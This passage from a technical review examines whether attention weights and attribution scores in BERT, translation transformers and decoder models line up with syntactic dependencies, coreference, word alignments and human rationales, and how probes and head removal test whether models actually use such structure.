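and counted how often it was right. They also ran the test in reverse, from parents to dependents. The correct answers came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with grammatical annotation. For comparison they used a positional baseline, which always picks the word at one fixed distance, and they gave it the best distance for each relation.

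BERT splits some words into pieces, about 8% of them in these articles, while a treebank annotates whole words. Clark and colleagues added up the weights that go to a word's pieces and averaged the weights that come from them. Suppose BERT split "cats" into "cat" and "s". If "fed" gives the pieces 0.3 and 0.2, it gives "cats" 0.5. If the pieces give "fed" 0.6 and 0.2, "cats" gives "fed" 0.4. Each word's weights still add up to 1. (Vig and Belinkov had instead assigned a word's grammatical features to all its pieces, which lets a word in four pieces count four times.)

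| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Positional baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | *fed* the *cats* | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner | *the cats* | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object of a preposition | *in* the *garden* | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject | *she fed* | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Adjective | *old cats* | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun compound | *cat food* | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb particle | *give up* | 99.1 | 91.4 |

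The direct-object result is the most convincing. The baseline looks two words to the left of the object, which works for "fed the cats" but fails for "fed the old cats". A head that is right 86.8% of the time must be sensitive to something besides distance. The 99.1% for particles is much weaker evidence, because the baseline already reaches 91.4%. The subject head clearly beats its baseline with an accuracy of only 58.5%, while the best head for noun compounds reaches 70.4% with no real advantage over its baseline, so comparing the heads' accuracies without the baselines would be misleading.

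No single head does well across all grammatical relations. When Clark and colleagues scored all relations together, the best head found the right parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a right-branching rule, which here always picks the next word as the parent.

They then asked how much grammar the heads contain together, with a probe that learns two numbers per head, one for each direction of attention:

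$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k \alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$, and $k$ runs over the heads. The probe has 288 learned numbers and found the right parent for 61% of words. The larger version that reached 77% adds word vectors and can rely on different heads for different word pairs. When applied to a BERT whose weights were mostly random, this larger version found the right parent for only 30% of words.

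In a fourth comparison, a small network that saw only the word vectors and the distance between words reached 58%. Attention alone did only slightly better, but attention and word vectors together reached 77%, 19 points higher. Part of that 77% comes from what the probe learned from annotated trees, so the figure measures how much grammar a trained probe can extract from attention. The most-attended-word test needs no training, apart from choosing the head.

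### Whole trees

Taking the most-attended word for each word separately need not produce a tree. Suppose that "she" gives 0.5 to "cats" and 0.4 to "fed", while "cats" gives 0.6 to "she" and 0.3 to "fed". Each picks the other as its parent, and neither connects to the verb. A maximum-spanning-tree algorithm avoids this by choosing, from all the trees without loops, the one with the largest total weight. With "fed" as the root, there are three possible trees:

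- both words depend on "fed": 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7
- "she" depends on "cats", which depends on "fed": 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8
- "cats" depends on "she", which depends on "fed": 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0

The algorithm picks the last of these, which gets the subject right and the object wrong.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, applied both methods to the large version of BERT, which has 384 heads, and to RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained for longer on more data. Their sentences came from an English treebank in the Universal Dependencies format, which uses one set of annotation rules for many languages. They ignored the direction of links. They also used a BERT with random weights as a baseline, which Clark and colleagues had done only for the probe, and again reported its best head for each relation.

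| Relation | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) | Positional baseline (%) | Random BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Determiner | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

These results are for the most-attended-word method, and they agree well with those of Clark and colleagues. Random BERT shows that the network's design and the freedom to pick the best of 384 heads aren't enough to produce the match, so training must be responsible. But training can also produce a head that always attends to the previous word, and such a head would easily beat random BERT. Only the positional baseline guards against this. For example, the adjective result is 84.0%, compared with 11.1% for random weights and 78.7% for a fixed distance.

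For whole trees, Htut and colleagues found that trained models usually beat a right-branching tree slightly. Even this small margin overstates how well attention did, because they gave the correct root to the spanning-tree algorithm but not to the right-branching tree. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, gave the root to both. The best single head in BERT's base version then found the correct parent for 37.2% of words, compared with 35.5% for the right-branching tree.

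RoBERTa's scores raise a doubt about the method. RoBERTa outperforms BERT on a wide range of language tasks, but it did worse on nearly every relation in the most-attended-word test. When Htut and colleagues extracted relations from spanning trees instead, RoBERTa scored higher than all the BERT models on the four relations they plotted. Both tests used the same attention weights, so the ranking of the two models depends on how researchers extract the links. Further training on sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical hardly changed BERT's scores (for objects, the score fell from 86.4% to 84.2%). Perhaps the extra training didn't require different attention patterns, or perhaps the test is too coarse to detect what changed.

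### The parser, the annotation and the choice of head

Every alignment score compares attention with an existing analysis of the sentence. Vig and Belinkov used spaCy, an automatic parser, so their scores measure agreement with spaCy, including its mistakes. Clark and colleagues used a treebank, which avoids most parser errors, but their scores still depend on the annotators' conventions.

How well a head appears to follow grammar depends on these annotation conventions. In "the cat's food", the treebank marks "cat" as the possessive dependent, but one BERT head picked out the "'s", which Clark and colleagues counted as correct. In "slept in the garden", the older scheme they used links "slept" to "in" and "in" to "garden", whereas Universal Dependencies links "slept" directly to "garden" and treats "in" as a marker on the noun. A head that joins verbs to prepositions would score well under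 the older scheme and badly under Universal Dependencies.

Limisiewicz and colleagues tested this by changing the annotation to suit BERT. For instance, Universal Dependencies makes "animal" the root of "cat is an animal" and attaches "cat" to it, but they made "is" the root. They made similar changes to lists and to sentences that begin with "there is". With up to four heads averaged, the changes raised accuracy on subjects from 70.1% to 76.0%. They took this as a sign that BERT's syntax differs systematically from Universal Dependencies.

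But the positional baseline for subjects rose much further, from 24.6% to 45.8%, presumably because a subject is more often right next to "is" than next to the noun after it. So BERT's lead over the baseline shrank from 45.5 points to 30.2. The new annotation agrees better with BERT but also makes the task easier, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each. For clauses that serve as subjects, which are rare, the same changes lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 24.1% in one direction of attention.

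Choosing the best head after the fact can also inflate the results. Clark and colleagues had 288 candidates for each relation (144 heads in two directions) and reported the one with the highest score. The highest score among so many candidates is usually due partly to luck, and luck could easily produce a lead of 0.2 points, as on noun compounds. Choosing the head on one set of sentences and testing it on another corrects for this. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose heads on European Parliament proceedings and tested them on news and Wikipedia text. A single head still reached 84.9% on objects, against a baseline of 39.2%, and 95.2% on determiners, against 56.5%, so lucky selection does not explain the strongest specialised heads.

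Only ten annotated sentences were needed to select groups of heads that beat the positional baseline on most relations, although relations between clauses needed many more. Limisiewicz and colleagues combined 48 heads to build trees with the correct parent for 52.0% of words. This is far better than any single head but well below the trained probe's 77%, although they did not test the probe on the same sentences.

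### Other languages

Grammar is hard to separate from word order in English, because subjects, verbs and objects have fairly fixed places. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, ran the spanning-tree test on multilingual BERT in 18 languages, using translations of the same 1,000 sentences. Their baseline linked every pair of adjacent words. The best head beat this baseline in all 18 languages, by margins ranging from 1 percentage point in French, Italian and Chinese to 13 in Czech and German. In English, the best head scored 47% and the baseline 36%.

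The result for subjects is much stronger. In Hindi the verb comes last and the object usually comes between the subject and the verb, so guessing the word at the best fixed distance from the verb finds only 10% of subjects, against 39% in English. The same attention head found 52% in Hindi and 60% in English. A head that had only learned a typical English distance would have failed in Hindi. This comparison is probably better evidence that a head follows grammar than any of the English scores.

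The two multilingual studies disagree on Turkish and Korean. Ravishankar and colleagues' trees scored slightly above their baseline in Turkish (55% against 52%) and clearly above it in Korean (64% against 55%). Limisiewicz and colleagues also used multilingual BERT, but their trees scored well below their baseline in both Turkish (29.3% against 38.8%) and Korean (28.8% against 49.3%). They suggested that BERT had seen too little text in such languages.

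The methods differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Ravishankar and colleagues ignored the direction of links and reported the head that scored best on the test sentences themselves. Limisiewicz and colleagues took direction into account and chose their heads using other treebanks. Ravishankar and colleagues note that Korean treebanks differ in their annotation, so a head chosen under one set of conventions can fail under another for reasons unrelated to the model. Word pieces are also a problem, because multilingual BERT splits Chinese text and Japanese kanji into single characters, and some of its attention there may join characters into words instead of linking separate words.

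Attention may be able to represent a tree even when its heads score low. When Ravishankar and colleagues trained multilingual BERT to parse, the best head's score rose from 47% to 71% in English and from 53% to 78% in Czech, though they measured this on the sentences used for training. The French score rose only from 41% to 45%. Training only the value vectors, and not the queries and keys that determine the attention weights, still raised the English score to 64%. This is possible because new values in lower layers change the attention in higher ones.

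### Decoder models since 2024

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and its relatives, as it does in the field as a whole. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models that appeared by July 2025. BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results, and 69% of the papers covered only English. The great majority of the papers reported that the models had learned syntax. Graichen and colleagues caution that positive findings are more likely to be published, and that 81% of the work observed the models without intervening in them.

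The tests need changes before they work on a decoder. Ravishankar and colleagues multiplied the attention weight from word A to word B by the weight from B to A before building a tree, and *More Room for Language* (2024) used the same step to compare language models. In a decoder, one of the two weights is always zero, so every product is zero and no tree can be built. Null attention also causes problems in large decoders, where Barbero and colleagues counted many sink heads. These heads leave little attention for an alignment score to measure.

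In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) adapted the most-attended-word test by taking the largest weight between a word and any other, in whichever direction exists. This creates an imbalance, because later tokens divide their attention among more words. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the tenth token gives an average of 0.1 to each token it can attend to, but receives about 0.002 from each later one. Correcting for this made little difference to their results.

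They applied the test at many points during training, to very small GPT-2 models and to Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In both families, the score jumped within a short period, which in Pythia came at around 512 million tokens of training text. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, had already found such a jump when they retrained BERT from scratch. It coincided with a steep fall in BERT's prediction error. In both studies, the models became better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences soon after the jump. Specialised heads therefore also form in models that, unlike BERT, read only from left to right. The timing suggests that these heads matter to the model, but it can't prove that the model uses them.

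Other recent studies of decoders use more than the attention weights. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word of a subject, object or modifier relation, then checked whether their output made the other word a more likely prediction. This check involves the value vectors, which the older tests leave out.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) used probes on the models' vectors and again found large differences between relations. Distance between the words explained part of the variation. Relations with more diverse parent words were also harder to recover, largely independently of distance. A positional baseline doesn't account for this diversity, so a head could beat it on some relation partly because the same few parent words keep recurring.

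*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) located syntax-sensitive heads by changing their outputs instead of reading their attention weights. It examined translation in three multilingual decoders, Llama 3, Aya Expanse and mGPT. The researchers replaced one head's output with its output from a different input and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted towards that input's syntax. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, the most influential head had up to three to five times the average effect of the heads in its layer. In mGPT the ratio stayed below two, and the effect was spread over many heads. A search for the single best head, as in the 2019 tests, would therefore miss much more in mGPT than in the other two models.

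## Do explanations line up with meaning and with human judgement?

Dependency trees record only grammatical links within a sentence. They don't link a pronoun to a person named two sentences earlier, or a word to its translation in another language. Annotators can mark both kinds of link by hand, as well as the words on which they would base a decision. Researchers have judged explanations against all three kinds of annotation.

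### Coreference

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing. In "Ford recalled 900 trucks. The carmaker said the vehicles had faulty brakes", "the carmaker" refers back to "Ford" and "the vehicles" to "900 trucks". The earlier expression in each pair is called the antecedent.

Clark and colleagues tested whether any of BERT's attention heads links such expressions. They applied the most-attended-word test to the main word of each expression with an antecedent ("carmaker" in "the carmaker"). They counted a head as right if the most-attended word was the main word of any of that expression's antecedents. They used texts from CoNLL-2012, a collection with coreference annotations, and cut each one to 128 tokens.

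They compared the heads with three rules. The first picks the nearest other expression, and the second picks the nearest one with the same main word. The third looks for an expression with identical wording, then one with the same main word, then one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any expression. It stops at the first check that produces a match and picks the nearest match.

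| Method | All (%) | Pronouns (%) | Names (%) | Other nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest expression | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Series of checks | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT's best head (layer 5, head 4) | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The head's lead over main-word matching is only 6 points on names, which writers often repeat, but 17 points on pronouns and 18 on other nouns. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms loosely, but the series of checks does slightly better without any knowledge of word meaning. In the Ford example, singular and plural alone are enough to connect "the carmaker" with "Ford" and "the vehicles" with "900 trucks", while both simpler rules fail. A head that got both right could be matching meaning, number or a mixture, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

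The test is also easier than real coreference resolution because it includes only expressions that have an antecedent, so the head never has to detect that "Ford" is new to the text. A full neural system from 2015 scored 83% on uncut documents, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### Alignment error rate

Word alignment links the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. It suits translation transformers well because their encoder processes the source sentence and their decoder generates the translation token by token. The decoder's cross-attention gives each new token a row of weights over the source tokens. A researcher can link each new token to the source token with the largest weight and compare these links with hand-made ones.

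The usual measure is the alignment error rate, which Och and Ney introduced. Annotators mark unambiguous links as "sure" and ambiguous ones as "possible". *SpeechAlign* (2023) gives the formula as

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

where $A$ is the set of links under test, $S$ is the set of sure links, and $P$ contains both the possible links and the sure ones. Suppose a model translates "Ich habe den Film gesehen" as "I saw the film", with these invented results:

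| English word | Annotators' links | Largest attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ich (sure) | Ich |
| saw | gesehen (sure), habe (possible) | habe |
| the | den (sure) | Film |
| film | Film (sure) | Film |

Two of the four tested links are sure and three are at least possible, so the error rate is 1 − (2 + 3) / (4 + 4) = 0.375, or 37.5%. The link from "saw" to "habe" adds half as much to the error rate as the wrong link from "the" to "Film".

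If the annotators don't distinguish sure links from possible ones, the error rate equals one minus the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are correct) with recall (the share of true links found). *WSPAlign* (2023) uses the error rate only as a secondary measure, citing earlier criticism that it favours precision over recall.

### Attention, gradients and vector lengths

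In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) object to inferring word alignments from attention weights at all. (This is not Yanzhuo Ding, whose team applied LRP to translation models.) The decoder computes its attention weights before it chooses a word. A translation of "Ich habe gestern den Film gesehen" could begin with "I" or "Yesterday", and the weights at the first step are the same either way, even though "I" comes from "Ich" and "Yesterday" from "gestern". Gradients avoid this problem because they are calculated for a particular output word.

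Ding and colleagues multiplied the gradient for each source word by that word's vector. They also averaged the result over 30 copies of the input with random noise in the word vectors to make it steadier, a technique called SmoothGrad. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied attention weights by vector lengths. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) kept the plain weights but ignored those on the end-of-sentence marker and the final full stop. All three teams trained German-to-English transformers on the same corpus and tested them on the same 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs.

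| Method | Source | Error for the word being written (%) | Error for the word just read (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | Ding and colleagues | 53.4 | |
| Attention weights, best layer | Kobayashi and colleagues | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weight × vector length, best layer | Kobayashi and colleagues | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention weights without end tokens | Ferrando and Costa-jussà | 39.3 | 23.5 |
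| Gradient × word vector | Ding and colleagues | 77.7 | |
| The same with SmoothGrad | Ding and colleagues | 36.4 | |

GIZA++, a program made only for word alignment, has an error rate of 21.0%.

The two columns of results differ because the decoder reads the last word it wrote while choosing the next. For example, when it writes "film", it has just read "the". Kobayashi and colleagues found that earlier layers attend to the source word for the word just read ("den"), and later layers to the source word for the word being written ("Film"). The error rates for the word just read are much lower, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that these links explain less about the model's output. They show which source word matches a word already in the translation, not which one led to the next word.

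The choice of layer also affects the error rate more than multiplying by vector length does. Averaged over all layers, plain weights have an error rate of about 68% in both settings. Using the answer key to pick the best layer lowers it by 21 percentage points for the word being written and 39 for the word just read. Including vector lengths then lowers it by only another 5 or 6 points.

A gradient score can also do badly because it measures influence on the output, whereas annotators only link words that translate each other. Ding and colleagues describe a German sentence with "nur" ("only"), which the English reference translation omits. A method that records only the size of the gradient gave "nur" a high score for the word "should", but the signed version showed that "nur" had made "should" less likely.

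### When a wrong link describes the model correctly

Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked into why attention makes so many alignment errors. In one of their examples, the decoder has written "ladies and" and can predict "gentlemen" with little help from the German source. To test this, they added slight noise to the vectors of the source words and, separately, to those of the translation so far, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. The probability of "gentlemen" varied a great deal when they added noise to the translation so far.

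At such steps, the cross-attention goes mostly to the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop. The marker's value vector has a length of almost zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing, as with the no-op in BERT, and the decoder relies more on the text it has already generated. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model five times from different random starting points, and in one run the full stop had this role instead of the marker.

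The pattern also appears across the test set. The model put more than half of its attention on the end tokens for 49.1% of prepositions, which often follow from an earlier word (as "for" follows from "thanking"), compared with 4.5% of auxiliary verbs. Misplaced links of this kind made up 60.6% of all errors for the word being written. An annotator links "gentlemen" to its German counterpart and has no way to record that the model predicted the word from "ladies and". Many of the links counted as errors may therefore describe the model correctly, although Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined the mechanism in detail for only one sentence.

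The error rate also ignores translated words with no counterpart in the source. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, therefore proposed a test that covers every word. They gave a second network only the words that an explanation ranked highest, from both the source and the translation so far, and trained it to predict the translation model's next word. They measured its success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the network is still choosing between. For a transformer, the results were:

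- 5.5 for a form of leave-one-out that replaces a word's vector with zeros
- 10.7 for the size of the gradient
- 13.8 for attention
- 119.5 for gradient × word vector without SmoothGrad

This test needs no human annotation and is closer to a test of faithfulness. But the second network is newly trained, so it may use the highlighted words in a way the translation model does not.

### Teaching a student model

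Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, ranked eight attribution methods by how much they helped another model translate. They ran a trained translation model, the teacher, on many sentence pairs and used each method to produce a grid of scores between source and translation tokens. They then trained a student model from scratch on 220,000 pairs, combining the grids with the scores in its attention heads. The student also received a grid at test time.

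They measured translation quality with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. From German to English, with Marian-MT as the teacher and the grids multiplied into the student's attention scores, the results included:

| Method behind the grid | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No grid | 25.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 |
| Gradient × activation in the encoder's last layer | 37.7 |
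| Attention | 45.8 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 |

Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and records how much another token's vector changes. Grids of random numbers reduced BLEU to 23.0, so the gains depend on what the grids contain. Attention and value zeroing again performed best when Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaced the reference translations with the teacher's own, a change that makes the test more relevant to faithfulness.

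The size of the gains means little because, in the main experiment, the grids come from the reference translation that the student is supposed to produce, so they reveal part of the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore use the scores only to compare methods. Even this comparison has a weakness. The grids helped in the encoder's self-attention, where both sides of the grid normally stand for source tokens, but they rarely helped and often did harm in cross-attention, which links the source to the translation. The researchers suspect that a fixed grid misleads the student once its translation departs from the reference.

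They also trained a separate transformer to predict each method's grids from the sentence pairs. The better it predicted a method's three highest-scoring source tokens for each translated token, the more that method's grids had helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. The test may therefore favour patterns that a transformer can easily reproduce, whether or not they show how the teacher chose its words. This would give attention an advantage over gradients.

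Attention also did much worse with another teacher, the larger mBART. Adding mBART's attention grids to the student's scores, instead of multiplying, lowered BLEU from 26.1 to 25.0, while value zeroing raised it to 43.4. mBART's attention puts large weights on the last source token, much as attention in the smaller translation models does on end tokens.

### Word alignment in a decoder model

Decoder models have no cross-attention. The prompt contains the source text, the instructions and the translation so far. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, looked for word alignment in the ordinary attention heads of Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model. They had GPT-5-mini align the words of sample translations and scored every head by how often its largest weight on the source fell on the matching word. They kept the eight best heads for each language pair.

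In 78 test prompts, even these heads gave only 17% of their attention to the source text and 81% to other parts of the prompt, so a researcher who averaged over whole rows would hardly see the alignment.

Fuxa and Macháček use the heads to translate live speech. The model drafts a few words ahead, and the system releases them only as long as their strongest source link falls within the speech heard so far, give or take a word. With a delay of about two seconds, the system reached a BLEU score of 28.8 from English to German, compared with 22.4 for a baseline from the organisers of a shared task. From English to Chinese, it scored 36.0, below the baseline's 40.9. The two systems differ in more than their use of attention, so these scores don't measure how accurate the links are. Translating this way also requires only an estimate of how far into the source the draft has got, whereas an explanation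 would have to show why the model chose a word.

### Overlap with human rationales

A rationale is the set of words that someone offers as the reason for a decision. If $H$ is the set of words a person marked and $M$ the set that an explanation ranks highest, two common scores are intersection over union and token F1:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2\,|M \cap H|}{|M| + |H|}$$

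Suppose a person marks "acting" and "superb" in "The acting is superb", and an explanation ranks "superb" first, "The" second and "acting" third. If the researcher takes the top two words, one word is in both sets and three are in at least one, so the IoU is 1/3 and the F1 score is 0.5. Taking the top three words from the same ranking raises the scores to 0.67 and 0.8, so the result depends on the cut-off.

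In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) used correlation, which needs no cut-off, to compare integrated gradients with human explanations. They studied the same entailment task as Rocktäschel and colleagues, using a dataset in which people had written sentences to fool a model, then explained in their own words why the correct label was right and why the model might have got it wrong.

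To turn these explanations into scores for input words, three members of the research team read 60 explanations and marked the words each writer seemed to consider important. The team also tried two automatic methods, one of which checked whether each input word appeared in the explanation. For each example, they correlated the human scores with the absolute values of the integrated gradients. They then subtracted the correlation obtained with an explanation written for a different example, since some words may score highly in any context.

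| Model | Match, base version | Match, large version | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.39 | 0.27 | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.31 | 0.21 | 50.5 | 55.4 |
| ELECTRA | 0.33 | 0.20 | 52.3 | 58.1 |

The match scores compare the explanations with words that people marked by hand. In all three model families, the large version was more accurate, but the base version matched people better. Smaller models do not always match people better, though. A recurrent network scored 0.29, and a very simple model that ignores word order scored 0.04.

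Accuracy did not predict the match either. Accuracy and the match had a correlation of 0.42 across all the models, but this was due entirely to the word-order-blind model, which did badly on both. Without it, the correlation was −0.04. Prasad and colleagues also expected models with a better match to rely less on crude shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. They found no such relationship on a separate test set built to detect these shortcuts.

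The dataset limits what we can conclude from these numbers. It has explanations only for cases in which people fooled a model, so Prasad and colleagues analysed only wrong predictions. The people who wrote the explanations were describing the mistakes of the model they had fooled, not those of the eight models in the study, and they mixed reasons for the correct label with guesses about the error. The automatic scores agreed only weakly with the words marked by hand (correlations of 0.24 and 0.14), though they also favoured the base versions. The difference in size between the base and large versions is tiny compared with the growth of language models since then, so the trend may not continue in today's systems.

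Researchers can use eye-tracking to find out what matters to readers without asking them. They record how long readers' eyes rest on each word and compare these times with attention weights or attribution scores. This assumes that people look longest at what matters most, but they also slow down at long or unfamiliar words that have no bearing on the answer. In work cited by Prasad and colleagues, Das and colleagues found that models answering questions about pictures often attend to different regions than people do.

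### Bad explanation or unhuman model?

Prasad and colleagues assumed that integrated gradients describe the model accurately, so they used the comparison with people to judge the model. Ding and colleagues judged the explanation instead, assuming that the hand-made links were right. Both compared machine scores with human ones, and readers cannot tell from low agreement which assumption was wrong.

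The human annotations can also be a source of error. Ding and colleagues could not separate errors in the translation model from errors in the explanation method or from ambiguity in the alignments. They advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for attribution methods and prefer simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as subject–verb agreement.

Agreement between explanations and human judgement can still be worth measuring, and sometimes it is the whole purpose. A translator who clicks on a word wants to see its counterpart in the source, regardless of how the model produced the translation. Prasad and colleagues make a broader case for agreement, citing experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people made better decisions with an AI system's help if they correctly understood when it would fail. On this view, a model that relies on the words people expect is worth having even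 if it is slightly less accurate.

However, that argument supports only models that reason in familiar ways, not explanations that are merely plausible. Research from 2026 found almost no correlation between how much explanations overlap with human rationales and how faithful they are.

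## Does a match with linguistic structure show that the model uses it?

A probe may read the part of speech of "cats" from BERT's vectors, and an attention head may link "cats" to its verb, even if neither pattern affects the words BERT predicts. Some information is present only as a by-product of other information. For instance, a vector that identifies the word "cats" also reveals that it is a plural noun. Ravichander and colleagues, cited in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task does not require them. Chen and colleagues compare such patterns to spandrels, the biological term for traits that arise as side effects, as the human chin may have.

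*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes classical probing, which tests whether a model's vectors correlate with a property, from causal probing, which tests whether changing the vectors changes the prediction.

### Control tasks for probes

Even the classical test is hard to interpret, because a large enough probe can learn a task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from this. They kept the vectors and the probe but replaced the labels with random ones. In their control task for parts of speech, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag in every sentence. If "cats" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, for example, it is labelled as a past-tense verb everywhere. Grammar doesn't predict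 these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

They also built a control task for finding a word's grammatical parent. They randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. The vectors came from ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT.

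| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parent | Bilinear (one matrix scores each word pair) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent | Network, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

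The large network finds parents more accurately than the bilinear probe, but it does even better on meaningless labels. Its 92.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors contain syntax. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, so the probe can memorise more.

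*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe would simply memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels reflects only the probe. Its prompt-based method reached 74.48% on such labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the study had shown the opposite.

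Researchers still use control tasks on larger models, adapting them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

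A control task can rule out memorisation by the probe, but researchers have to change something in the model to find out whether it uses the information.

### Removing attention heads

The simplest change is to switch off a head. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) did this in translation transformers whose encoders had 48 heads, after first labelling the heads with the most-attended-word test. A head counted as positional if its largest weight went to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and as syntactic if it beat the positional baseline for a grammatical relation by at least 10%. In an English-to-Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head for linking objects to their verbs was right 84% of the time, against a baseline of 46%.

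They then multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gate of head $i$, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. The decoder stayed fixed so that it could not compensate for the closed heads. Closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered BLEU by only 0.15 in a model trained on news and similar text, and closing 44 lowered it by 0.25 in the subtitle model.

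The penalty removed the syntactic and positional heads last. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had every function that Voita and colleagues had identified. If syntactic heads were useless by-products, the penalty should have removed them early, so this result counts against the spandrel explanation. But the heads that attend to adjacent words survived too, so survival was not specific to syntactic heads. The encoder also kept learning during pruning, and with very few heads left, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The surviving heads were therefore not always doing what they had done in the original model.

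In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads without further training. Their English-to-French transformer had 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention. Removing one at a time changed the BLEU score significantly for only eight of them, and in half of these cases the translations improved. Most layers could work with a single head. The clearest exception was the last layer of cross-attention, where keeping only the best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

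So a head can match grammar well and still be dispensable, at least by itself. But performance fell sharply when Michel and colleagues removed more than about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of those in a BERT model trained for entailment. Many individually dispensable heads must therefore have functions that the other heads can take over only up to a point.

BLEU and entailment accuracy are also imprecise measures of grammar, since a model can lose some grammatical ability and still score well. BLiMP tests grammar more directly, using pairs of English sentences in which only one is grammatical. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used it on seven language models. Switching off the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical phenomenon reduced accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. The average drop ranged from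 0.76% in one model to 20.91% in Google's Gemma.

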